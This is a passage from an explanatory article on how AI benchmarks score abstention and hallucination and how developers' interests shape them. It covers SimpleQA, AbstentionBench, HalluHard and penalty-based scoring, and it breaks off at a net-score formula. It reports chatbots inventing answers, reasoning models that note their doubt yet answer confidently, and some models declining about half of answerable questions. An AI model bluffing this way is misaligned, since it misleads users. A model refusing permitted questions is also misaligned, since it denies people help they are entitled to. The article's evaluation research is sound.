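# How AI benchmarks measure abstention and hallucination, and how developer interests shape benchmark design

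## What abstention and hallucination are, and who tests for them

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. When a user asks for a fact the model lacks, it may respond "I don't know" (abstention) or make up a plausible answer (hallucination). Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scoring rule determines which behaviour earns more points. Companies that build the models also created some of the best-known benchmarks.

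Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), for example, asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025 and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in Nature. ChatGPT sensibly said that the meaning depends on context, but then invented one, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters, and added that it traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. A correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but a model that didn't know this could have replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters.

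Newer models have replaced these three, and one of the newer ones may well get PGGB right. The problem would remain, because some facts, such as a private person's unlisted birthday, will be missing from any model. People also act on what models make up. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a technology reporter lost his job in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented.

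### Hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the same research, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Under this definition, a statement is checked against facts about the world. For example, it is false to say that the "P" in PGGB stands for "polynomial".

In an older usage, a hallucination is a departure from a source text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word back to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations that were disconnected from the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original article did not support, even if the passage was true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) labels this older sense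 faithfulness and the newer one factuality. Its example of unfaithfulness is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article reported that the regulator had approved it.

A claim that fails one test usually fails the other, but not always. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher working on general-knowledge questions would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that test designers state three things in advance: what counts as the truth, how much of that truth the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output then counts as a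 hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model gives a population of two million for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film. They mark the figure "unknown" rather than a hallucination, because the chosen source can neither confirm nor refute it. The older usage in summarisation would count it as a hallucination because nothing supports it. Much of the literature on benchmarks keeps to this broader sense, so the safest working definition of a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood or a claim that the supplied source does not support. Progress on one kind need not carry over to the other, since a model can become more faithful to documents while getting more facts about the world wrong.

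A wrong answer can also come from bad reasoning. Suppose a model controlling a web browser is told to press "Submit" on a page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports pressing Submit, it has hallucinated a button, but if it reads the page correctly and presses Cancel, it has made a bad choice. A clearer example of a reasoning error is a model that copies three prices correctly from a receipt but adds them up wrong.

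This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because anyone who sees only a wrong total cannot tell whether the model added incorrectly or invented a price. Kalai and colleagues deliberately avoid the problem by analysing errors in general, and they treat miscounting the letters in a word as a hallucination too. OpenAI goes further and equates a model's error rate on a test of short factual questions with its hallucination rate. That seems fair for such questions, which require little beyond recalling a fact such as a date, but it would be misleading for a mathematics benchmark.

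Liu and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues disagree more sharply about bluffing. Liu and colleagues exclude from hallucination what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Kalai and colleagues treat this behaviour as close to central, because they hold that the scoring of tests rewards it. The formal definition from Liu and colleagues does not really support their exclusion. It covers only the claims in the output, and a bluffed birthday is a false claim whatever happened inside the model. Since benchmarks normally record only outputs, they count bluffs as hallucinations.

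### Abstention and the replies that resemble it

Abstention is declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. The standard form is "I don't know." *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the research arm of Meta, which develops the Llama models, defines abstention more broadly as any response that refrains from answering directly. This includes replies that express uncertainty or point out what makes the question unanswerable, such as a false premise.

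A policy refusal looks much the same but has a different cause. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, a model may decline although its training data contained the relevant chemistry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which spans nine countries and the European Union, defines refusals in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as due to safeguards. These are the technical measures that developers build in to keep users from harmful information or actions. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise exclude refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright from what they study. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), instead uses "abstention" for all of these cases, and says a system should decline if the question has no answer, if the model's confidence is too low, or if answering would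 go against human values. This broad definition suits someone designing a chatbot, who has to decide when it should decline for any reason. It works badly for measurement, because a model that refused every harmless question about chemistry would appear to be good at recognizing what it doesn't know.

A hedged answer, by contrast, commits the model to a claim. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark SimpleQA. They use a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst and adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect despite the hedge. This grading ignores the fact that the hedge warns the user in a way a flat assertion would not. Liu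 and colleagues want tests to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true" for this reason. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting every reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining is a deliberate simplification.

A model can also respond by asking for clarification. Suppose a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for it. Kirichenko and colleagues count this as abstention. In a test that allows only one reply per question, asking has the same effect as saying "I don't know", because nobody can supply the weight. In a real conversation, asking helps the owner get an answer, whereas "I don't know" does not.

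Scoring can easily obscure these distinctions. SimpleQA grades a reply as "not attempted" when it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. As worded, that rule would cover a policy refusal or a clarifying question as well as "I don't know". A high count of unattempted questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when it lacks the information to answer, unless someone has read a sample of the replies. The Network's guidance recommends reading replies and, when there are too many to read by hand, running automated searches for typical refusal phrases.

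### Benchmarks, graders and leaderboards

SimpleQA is a simple example of a benchmark, with 4,326 short questions that each have one reference answer. For the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The evaluator runs the model on every question and passes each reply to a grader, which is the person or model that classifies answers. SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model. It receives the reply, the reference answer and written instructions, and grades the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Evaluators often call a model used this way an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an autograder, and they use one mainly because it can grade thousands of answers and apply the same criteria to every tested model.

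A scoring rule then turns the grades into a number. The most familiar number is accuracy, correct answers divided by all questions, and under it "I don't know" earns exactly what a wrong answer earns. (Usage varies: the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a single test an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a benchmark.)

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. Stanford University's HELM Capabilities, for example, compared 22 models on five benchmarks when it launched in 2025. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes leaderboards as the default way of judging progress in the field and cites reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to reach top scores on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

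Companies spend such sums because scores matter inside a developer as well as outside it. A developer, meaning a company or group that builds and releases models, tries out many versors before releasing one. According to Kalai and colleagues, benchmark scores guide the choice of training data, model architectures and algorithms, and finally the model released to the public. Suppose a team finds a method that makes a model say "I don't know" instead of making doubtful guesses. Accuracy falls, because a few of those guesses would have been right. If the team goes by accuracy, it drops the method, even if nobody wants a model that makes things up. This account comes largely from people inside a developer, who are well placed to know, but it doesn't measure how often such decisions go that way.

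Outside the company, benchmark scores help developers sell their models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an important marketing lever because customers use them to decide which model to adopt. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of the critical literature, reports earlier findings that companies also use them to attract investors. A good score is therefore worth money to a developer even if buyers haven't checked what the benchmark measures.

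### Who does the testing, and what a conflict of interest is

Developers test their own models, as do the businesses and public bodies that deploy them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, lists both groups as its audience, along with third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. Third-party evaluators are not entirely separate from the other groups. They often run benchmarks that someone else wrote, and the International Network advises them to compare their results with developers' reported scores to check that they have not tested a faulty copy of the model.

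A benchmark has an author who designs it, a funder who pays for it, an owner who controls who may see the questions, a grader whose verdicts become the score, a developer whose model is tested, and a publisher of the results. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI designed SimpleQA, owned the questions, supplied the grader, tested its own models alongside Anthropic's and published the scores. Because it also put the questions online, owning them gives it less of an advantage than owning a secret set would. Meta's position in AbstentionBench is similar, since a Llama model does the grading and Llama models are among those tested. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which its own models are tested. An evaluator can also have commercial ties to the developers it evaluates. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the data company Scale AI listed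 OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also evaluating their models.

Positions like these create conflicts of interest. The usual definition comes from medicine, where the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* applies the term to any situation in which a secondary interest could have too much influence on someone's judgement about a primary one. For a benchmark, the primary interest is accurate measurement. The secondary interest might be sales, investment or a researcher's career, all of which are legitimate in themselves. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest affects anyone's judgement, so the term implies nothing about a person's honesty, though people often hear it as an accusation.

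A developer's conflict of interest does not show whether a benchmark's results are biased, or in which direction. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong, which if anything made the test harder for OpenAI. On Meta's AbstentionBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had the best average results, and Meta's researchers reported that making Llama larger hardly helped. OpenAI and Meta still had a conflict of interest, because each chose the questions and the grader for a test of its own models.

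A researcher in this position may well object that others should judge the work and disregard the employer. The National Academies reply that most people who rely on a professional's decision cannot judge it for themselves, and that those who can may do so too late to prevent the damage. This argument is somewhat weaker for a benchmark whose questions and code are public, because a rival can rerun it within days. It applies fully when the questions are secret, and to the many readers who will only ever see the score. The Nature paper with the PGGB example is among the open cases because its code is public. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and one of the three chatbots shown inventing an answer in the paper was OpenAI's.

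## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

To measure abstention and hallucination, benchmark designers have to choose questions and decide what counts as a good reply to each. If a question has a known answer, the best reply gives it, and "I don't know" is a poor substitute but better than a wrong answer. If a question has no answer, the best reply is to decline. Most benchmarks focus on one of these cases, so the same model can look careful on one benchmark and reckless on another.

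### Hard questions with known answers

The people who wrote SimpleQA's questions, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, had to make sure each question had a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for instance, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped any question on which the two disagreed. A model taking this test should answer only when it is confident and otherwise abstain.

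*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of the same kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from contract law to programming languages. The questions were written by an AI agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent took facts from authoritative publications, turned them into questions with short, exact answers, and revised or deleted questions that were ambiguous, too easy or too similar to others. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" fits many cases, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine was too ambiguous to repair, so the agent deleted it.

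Models must answer AA-Omniscience questions from what they retained from training, without documents or a search engine. An AI agent does most of the writing of questions and answers, and people review the questions, so the test is quick to extend. Artificial Analysis had reached version 1.1 by November 2026, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). But if the agent misreads a fact and no reviewer notices, the error ends up in the answer key.

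### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench instead tests models on unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept 17 of them, and made three more by altering well-known mathematics and science tests. To make a word problem unanswerable, they deleted everything before its final question, so a model might be asked how many apples remain without being told how many there were at the start. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no agreed answer or depend on personal opinion. Others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, leave out necessary details, or don't make clear what the user wants.

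A model should abstain on all of these. The datasets also include answerable questions, because otherwise a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions.

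Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models their developers had built them from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Giving one of them more room to reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), made its answers more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes worsened it. The written working often expressed doubt, but the model gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because it rewards definite, confident answers.

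These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the result doesn't hold for every later one. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to reduce abstention by itself, and how a developer trains the model to reason probably matters more.

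Fan and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and tended to make things up about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented title leaves none. If that is right, a benchmark of invented items will make models look more cautious than they are when people ask about obscure but real things.

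### Documents, long answers and conversations

Some tests give the model the facts it needs. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one, FACTS Grounding, a part of Google's FACTS benchmark in which the model answers from a document. A good reply makes only claims that the document supports, even if the model knows more. This measures hallucination in the sense of unfaithfulness to a source, and models rank differently on it than on questions answered from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models from 2025. GPT-5 narrowly led Gemini 3 Pro on grounding, 69.6% to 69.0%, but trailed it 55.8% to 76.4% on questions answered from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% from memory.

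Fan and colleagues object that tests like this partly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the document. The objection has some merit, because a model that adds a true and useful fact from memory fails the test without misleading anyone. But in a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, information from outside the document could do harm, and the reader may be unable to spot it.

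Long answers are also hard to grade because one reply may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Graders usually split the reply into single claims and check each one. A widely used method called SAFE has a model write search queries for each claim and read the short extracts that Google Search returns. Fan and colleagues point out that an extract can leave out the relevant table or footnote, so SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false one because an extract is vaguely worded.

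The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. Outside programming, a grader picks five claims from each reply, looks up the cited sources, reads the full text where necessary, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when SimpleQA deliberately excludes questions whose answers change over time.

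Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation, probably because those errors were still in its input. In programming, the rate fell as conversations went on, because the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

A good reply on HalluHard makes only claims that its sources support. But the test gives little information about abstention. Its rate divides the hallucinated claims by all the claims that the grader could extract and verify, so a reply that says only "I don't know" does not affect the rate. Fan and colleagues check a fixed number of claims per reply to stop models from gaining by writing less. This helps when replies are long, but a model could still score well by making one safe claim and stopping.

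### How difficulty and web search change the rates

Hallucination rates for closely related models can differ widely between benchmarks. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had a rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics. On HalluHard, also without search, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. The two tests differ in their graders and in whether they require citations, but much of the gap comes from the questions. Neither rate is an estimate of how often people see false statements when they use ChatGPT for everyday tasks.

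Benchmark authors make their tests hard on purpose. They discard questions that every leading model answers correctly, because those questions can't help anyone compare the models. SimpleQA's trainers used OpenAI's models to screen questions, and Jackson and colleagues used models from many developers. Google's researchers started one part of FACTS with questions that reflected what many users wanted to know, but kept only the ones that were difficult for models.

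*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) shows how removing easy questions lowers scores. The researchers cleaned up SimpleQA for Google and, as a last step, cut it from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by removing ones that all the leading models they tried had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, about what one would expect from deleting 73 right answers. With a much harsher filter, a model that is right 95% of the time in ordinary use could fail half the test. Such a test can still be useful for ranking models, but its error rate applies only to the questions left after filtering.

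Web search raises scores. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on their version, SimpleQA Verified, when models can use tools. Search turns a test of memory into a fairly easy test of looking things up, which is why Haas and colleagues want people to run SimpleQA Verified without tools. Jackson and colleagues add that memory matters even for a model with a search engine, because a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

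Search helps less when the answer requires careful reading. On HalluHard, it halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and lowered that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. The improvement was greatest for invented references. In the questions about research papers, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its sources still didn't support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Unsupported claims remained common partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). A model's score without search is therefore a poor guide to how often it hallucinates with search.

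### Sorting replies into classes

SimpleQA sorts replies into three classes, while Jackson and colleagues use four. Their example question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel made from coal, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. A reply saying that the model isn't certain without checking a reliable source counts as not attempted.

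Hedged replies are harder to classify. Suppose a model says it doesn't know who came up with the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet. Jackson and colleagues tell their grader to class this as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's original rule, the mention of Goldman would probably have made the reply incorrect despite the hedge. Haas and colleagues changed that rule so that a reply naming several candidates counts as not attempted unless it settles on one. They wanted to stop models from gaining by listing guesses until one happens to be right. But under the new rule, a reply that lists three wrong names and settles on none also seems to count as not attempted, while one that offers just one of those names with a "perhaps" is marked incorrect.

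A model may also claim that a question has no answer. Haas and colleagues quote a model that was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department. It replied that the show never states the exact number, but the reference answer is seven. The revised instructions steer the grader towards marking such replies as not attempted. If the reference answer is right, however, the model has made a plausible but false claim about the show, which is a hallucination by the usual definition. Benchmarks therefore probably count some hallucinations as abstentions.

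Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions are also inconsistent about partial answers. They class "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0", because version numbers must match exactly. That is defensible, since 1.5 could refer to several releases, but their treatment of ordinary numbers is harder to defend. A reply of "28.1 million" is only partially correct if the reference answer is 28 million, but "100.2 million" is fully correct if it is 100 million. The instructions also accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73, although they require numbers to match to the last significant figure. These inconsistencies can affect a score, because AA-Omniscience's main index deducts a point for an incorrect answer but nothing for a partial one.

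Graders also have to handle replies that are incomplete or contain extra claims. For a question asking the names of Barack Obama's children, Haas and colleagues class "Malia" alone as incorrect. If a model names Malia but says it isn't sure about the other child, they class the reply as "not attempted". Neither reply gets any credit for Malia. Another model correctly named Sri Prakasa as the governor of Assam from February to May 1949, but added that he had served until May 1950, a year later than the date in the question. The revised grader ignores additions that don't contradict the reference answer, so it should mark this reply correct despite the doubtful date.

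Checking claims one by one doesn't work well for code, because a function may look invented if the grader can't see the earlier lines that define it. For HalluHard's programming questions, Fan and colleagues therefore grade the whole reply and count it as a hallucination if it contains a single invented package or function. Their averages combine the share of hallucinated replies in programming with the share of hallucinated claims in the other three subjects, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 30.2% doesn't mean that 30.2% of its claims were false.

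### Checking the grader and the answer key

Model graders make mistakes, so the people who use them compare a sample of the graders' verdicts with human verdicts. The table gives the results for four benchmarks, including *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which grades short descriptions of people, places and things.

| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Agreement with people | Source |
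|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | 298 of 300 replies | Wei and colleagues |
| AbstentionBench | Whether the model abstained | 88% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| HalluHard | Whether the cited source exists | 97.0% | Fan and colleagues |
| HalluHard | Whether the source supports the claim | 87.9% | Fan and colleagues |
| KGHaluBench | Whether the reply describes the right subject | 79.2% | Robertson and colleagues |
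| KGHaluBench | Whether the reply states a given fact | 87.7% | Robertson and colleagues |

Graders do best when they only have to compare a short reply with a reference answer, and worse when they have to interpret a source or judge what a long reply is about. People disagree about these judgments too. Fan and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, so nobody should expect a grader to reach 100%.

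The samples behind these percentages can be small or unrepresentative. Fan and colleagues used about 120 claims, all from questions about research papers, because reading the papers took the annotators around ten hours. Their grader beat a rival that used OpenAI's web search by three percentage points, or about four claims. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their grader on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the 88% isn't direct evidence of how well the grader judges reasoning models, whose replies may look quite different. They released the graded scores but not the individual replies, so rechecking the verdicts requires running the models again. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as AA-Omniscience's grader because it matched human grading better than three other models, but they don't say how often it matched.

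Haas and colleagues searched more systematically for replies that were hard to grade. They had SimpleQA's grader classify each reply ten times, using settings that made its classifications vary, and then read the replies with the least consistent results. The replies about *Severance* and the governor of Assam were among them. A random sample contains mostly easy replies, so it can show high agreement even when the grader performs close to chance on the difficult ones.

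Even a perfect grader will give wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. To estimate how often that happens in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect. Fifteen of the 56 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's, which left 28 faulty questions, or about 3%. Some were ambiguous, such as those that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed, such as two websites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

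A fault like this can make a correct answer look like a hallucination, because a model that gives the right date is marked wrong if the answer key has the wrong one. When the best models answered about 40% of SimpleQA correctly, the 3% of questions that were faulty hardly mattered, but they could account for more than half of the failures that remain for a model scoring 95.1% with web search.

SimpleQA Verified is the most thorough attempt to fix the benchmark. Haas and colleagues first removed repetitive questions, which cut the total from 4,326 to 2,664. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. They dropped another 809 because the source websites had restricted AI companies' use of their pages, a reason unrelated to accuracy. Balancing the topics and types of answer left 1,218 questions. They then compared sources, corrected what they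 could, and removed 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers.

That is 12% of the questions, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Haas and colleagues applied their own criteria. The higher rate may be partly because Haas and colleagues favoured difficult questions when they removed repetitive ones and balanced the topics. They often kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Three good models can fail the same question because the answer key is wrong, so filtering for difficulty tends to collect bad questions, and anyone who does it should check the key afterwards.

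Haas and colleagues also replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges. The original key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers on certain missions in 2019, and the grader had rejected 8,333. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. The cleaning had made the test easier, but the last difficulty filter made it harder again, so Gemini's final score was 55.6%, close to its 55.1% on the original SimpleQA.

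### Declining too often

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and some models often do. KGHaluBench picks subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the model must write a description of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, birthplace and children. Each correct detail earns one point, and a model that abstains gets one point out of three. Of the 25 models Robertson and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 55.9% of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined 49.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%.

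Abstaining did reduce hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject in 38.8% of their replies. Gemma rarely declined and described a different subject in 58.7% of its replies, while Llama declined far more often and described a different subject in 30.0%. But Robertson and colleagues argue that a model that declines half of all questions is much less useful, and they would like a model to tell the user where to find the answer when it abstains.

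A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is too cautious, because it may not have known the answers. To find out, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it declined and see how many it got right. KGHaluBench also counts refusals and evasions of any kind as abstentions, so the model may have declined some questions for reasons other than missing knowledge.

The point awarded for abstaining also has a large effect on the results. A model that declined every question would score about 33% before Robertson and colleagues adjust for difficulty, and six of the 25 models scored less than that. GPT-oss-20B earned roughly 19 of its 29 percentage points by abstaining. GPT-4.1 mini declined only 0.4% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined half, but their scores were nearly the same, at 48.1% and 49.6%.

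## Choosing the score: accuracy, penalties and hallucination rates

KGHaluBench, unusually, gives points for abstaining. Accuracy, the most common score, gives none, and nearly all the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed score "I don't know" as a failure. A benchmark designer can instead deduct points for wrong answers, but must then decide how many to deduct.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

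Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so on average:

- answering earns 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p points
- abstaining earns 0 points

Answering therefore beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 questions like this, the model would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. Its accuracy would still be higher than that of a model that always abstained.

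Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version that holds whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. They assume only that the grader gives full credit or none, gives none for abstaining, and would accept at least one answer. The last assumption fails when a question has no answer, so the proof doesn't apply to a test like AbstentionBench, where declining is the right response. The proof also shows only how a model can maximise its accuracy. Whether real models guess for this reason depends on how developers train and select them.

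The effect is clear in two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA without stating the scoring rule in the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, by 4.6 percentage points. That lead amounts to about 200 more correct answers over 4,326 questions. But o4-mini also gave about 2,400 more wrong answers, or 12 for each additional correct one.

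OpenAI's 2025 blog post makes a similar comparison with somewhat different figures, taken from OpenAI's own report on GPT-5. A model labelled gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Kalai and colleagues ran the models with default settings through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, which may account for some of the difference. In both comparisons, o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes far more errors.

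### Pricing a wrong answer

To discourage guessing, a benchmark can give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. A model that answers with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. Answering pays if this is more than zero:

p − L(1 − p) > 0, so p(1 + L) > L, so p > L/(1 + L)

The fraction L/(1 + L) is the confidence threshold, t. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a date. With L = 1, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. With L = 3, answering earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

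The table applies four penalties to the SimpleQA results above. Scores are in points per 100 questions, and a model that never answered would score 0 in every row.

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −171.2 | −670.6 |

The row for L = 0 shows accuracy. The lower rows are somewhat unfair to both models, since neither was told that errors would lose them 3 or 9 points. Their behaviour depends on the instructions, and GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two when both are told to guess if unsure.

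The idea of penalising errors long predates chatbots. Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* concerned machines that classify patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject an input instead. Under Chow's rule, the machine should reject an input if the probability that its best guess is right is below a fixed threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. Examiners have used the same principle. In a multiple-choice exam with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer sets the threshold at 20%, so a blind guess earns nothing on average.

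The right penalty depends on what people will use the answers for. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't attach numbers to the ranking, so they imply only that L should be greater than zero.

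An evaluator can be quite unsure about the right penalty, L, and still be confident that GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini. Their scores are 16.0 − 20.8L and 20.6 − 76.8L, which are equal when L = 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. GPT-5-mini therefore scores higher if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the figures in OpenAI's blog post, the ranking changes at an even lower penalty, about 0.04.

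It is less clear whether GPT-5-mini's answers are better than no answers at all. Its score is positive only if the penalty L is below 0.77, and o4-mini's only if L is below 0.27. For the same replies, GPT-5-mini would score 5.6 points with a penalty of 0.5 and −4.8 with a penalty of 1.

Benchmark designers can also create these incentives by rewarding abstention. In Kalai and colleagues' version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. With t = 50%, GPT-5-mini scores 47.6 out of 100 and o4-mini scores 21.9. Subtracting 50 from each score and doubling the result gives −4.8 and −56.2 again, so the two scales always rank models in the same order. But 47.6 looks mediocre while −4.8 looks like a failure, so readers need to know the score for never answering, which is 50 on this scale and 0 on the other.

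### Net score, coverage and the model that never answers

Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty of this kind for SimpleQA and left its size open. Jackson and colleagues set it to L = 1 for AA-Omniscience, which gives:

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

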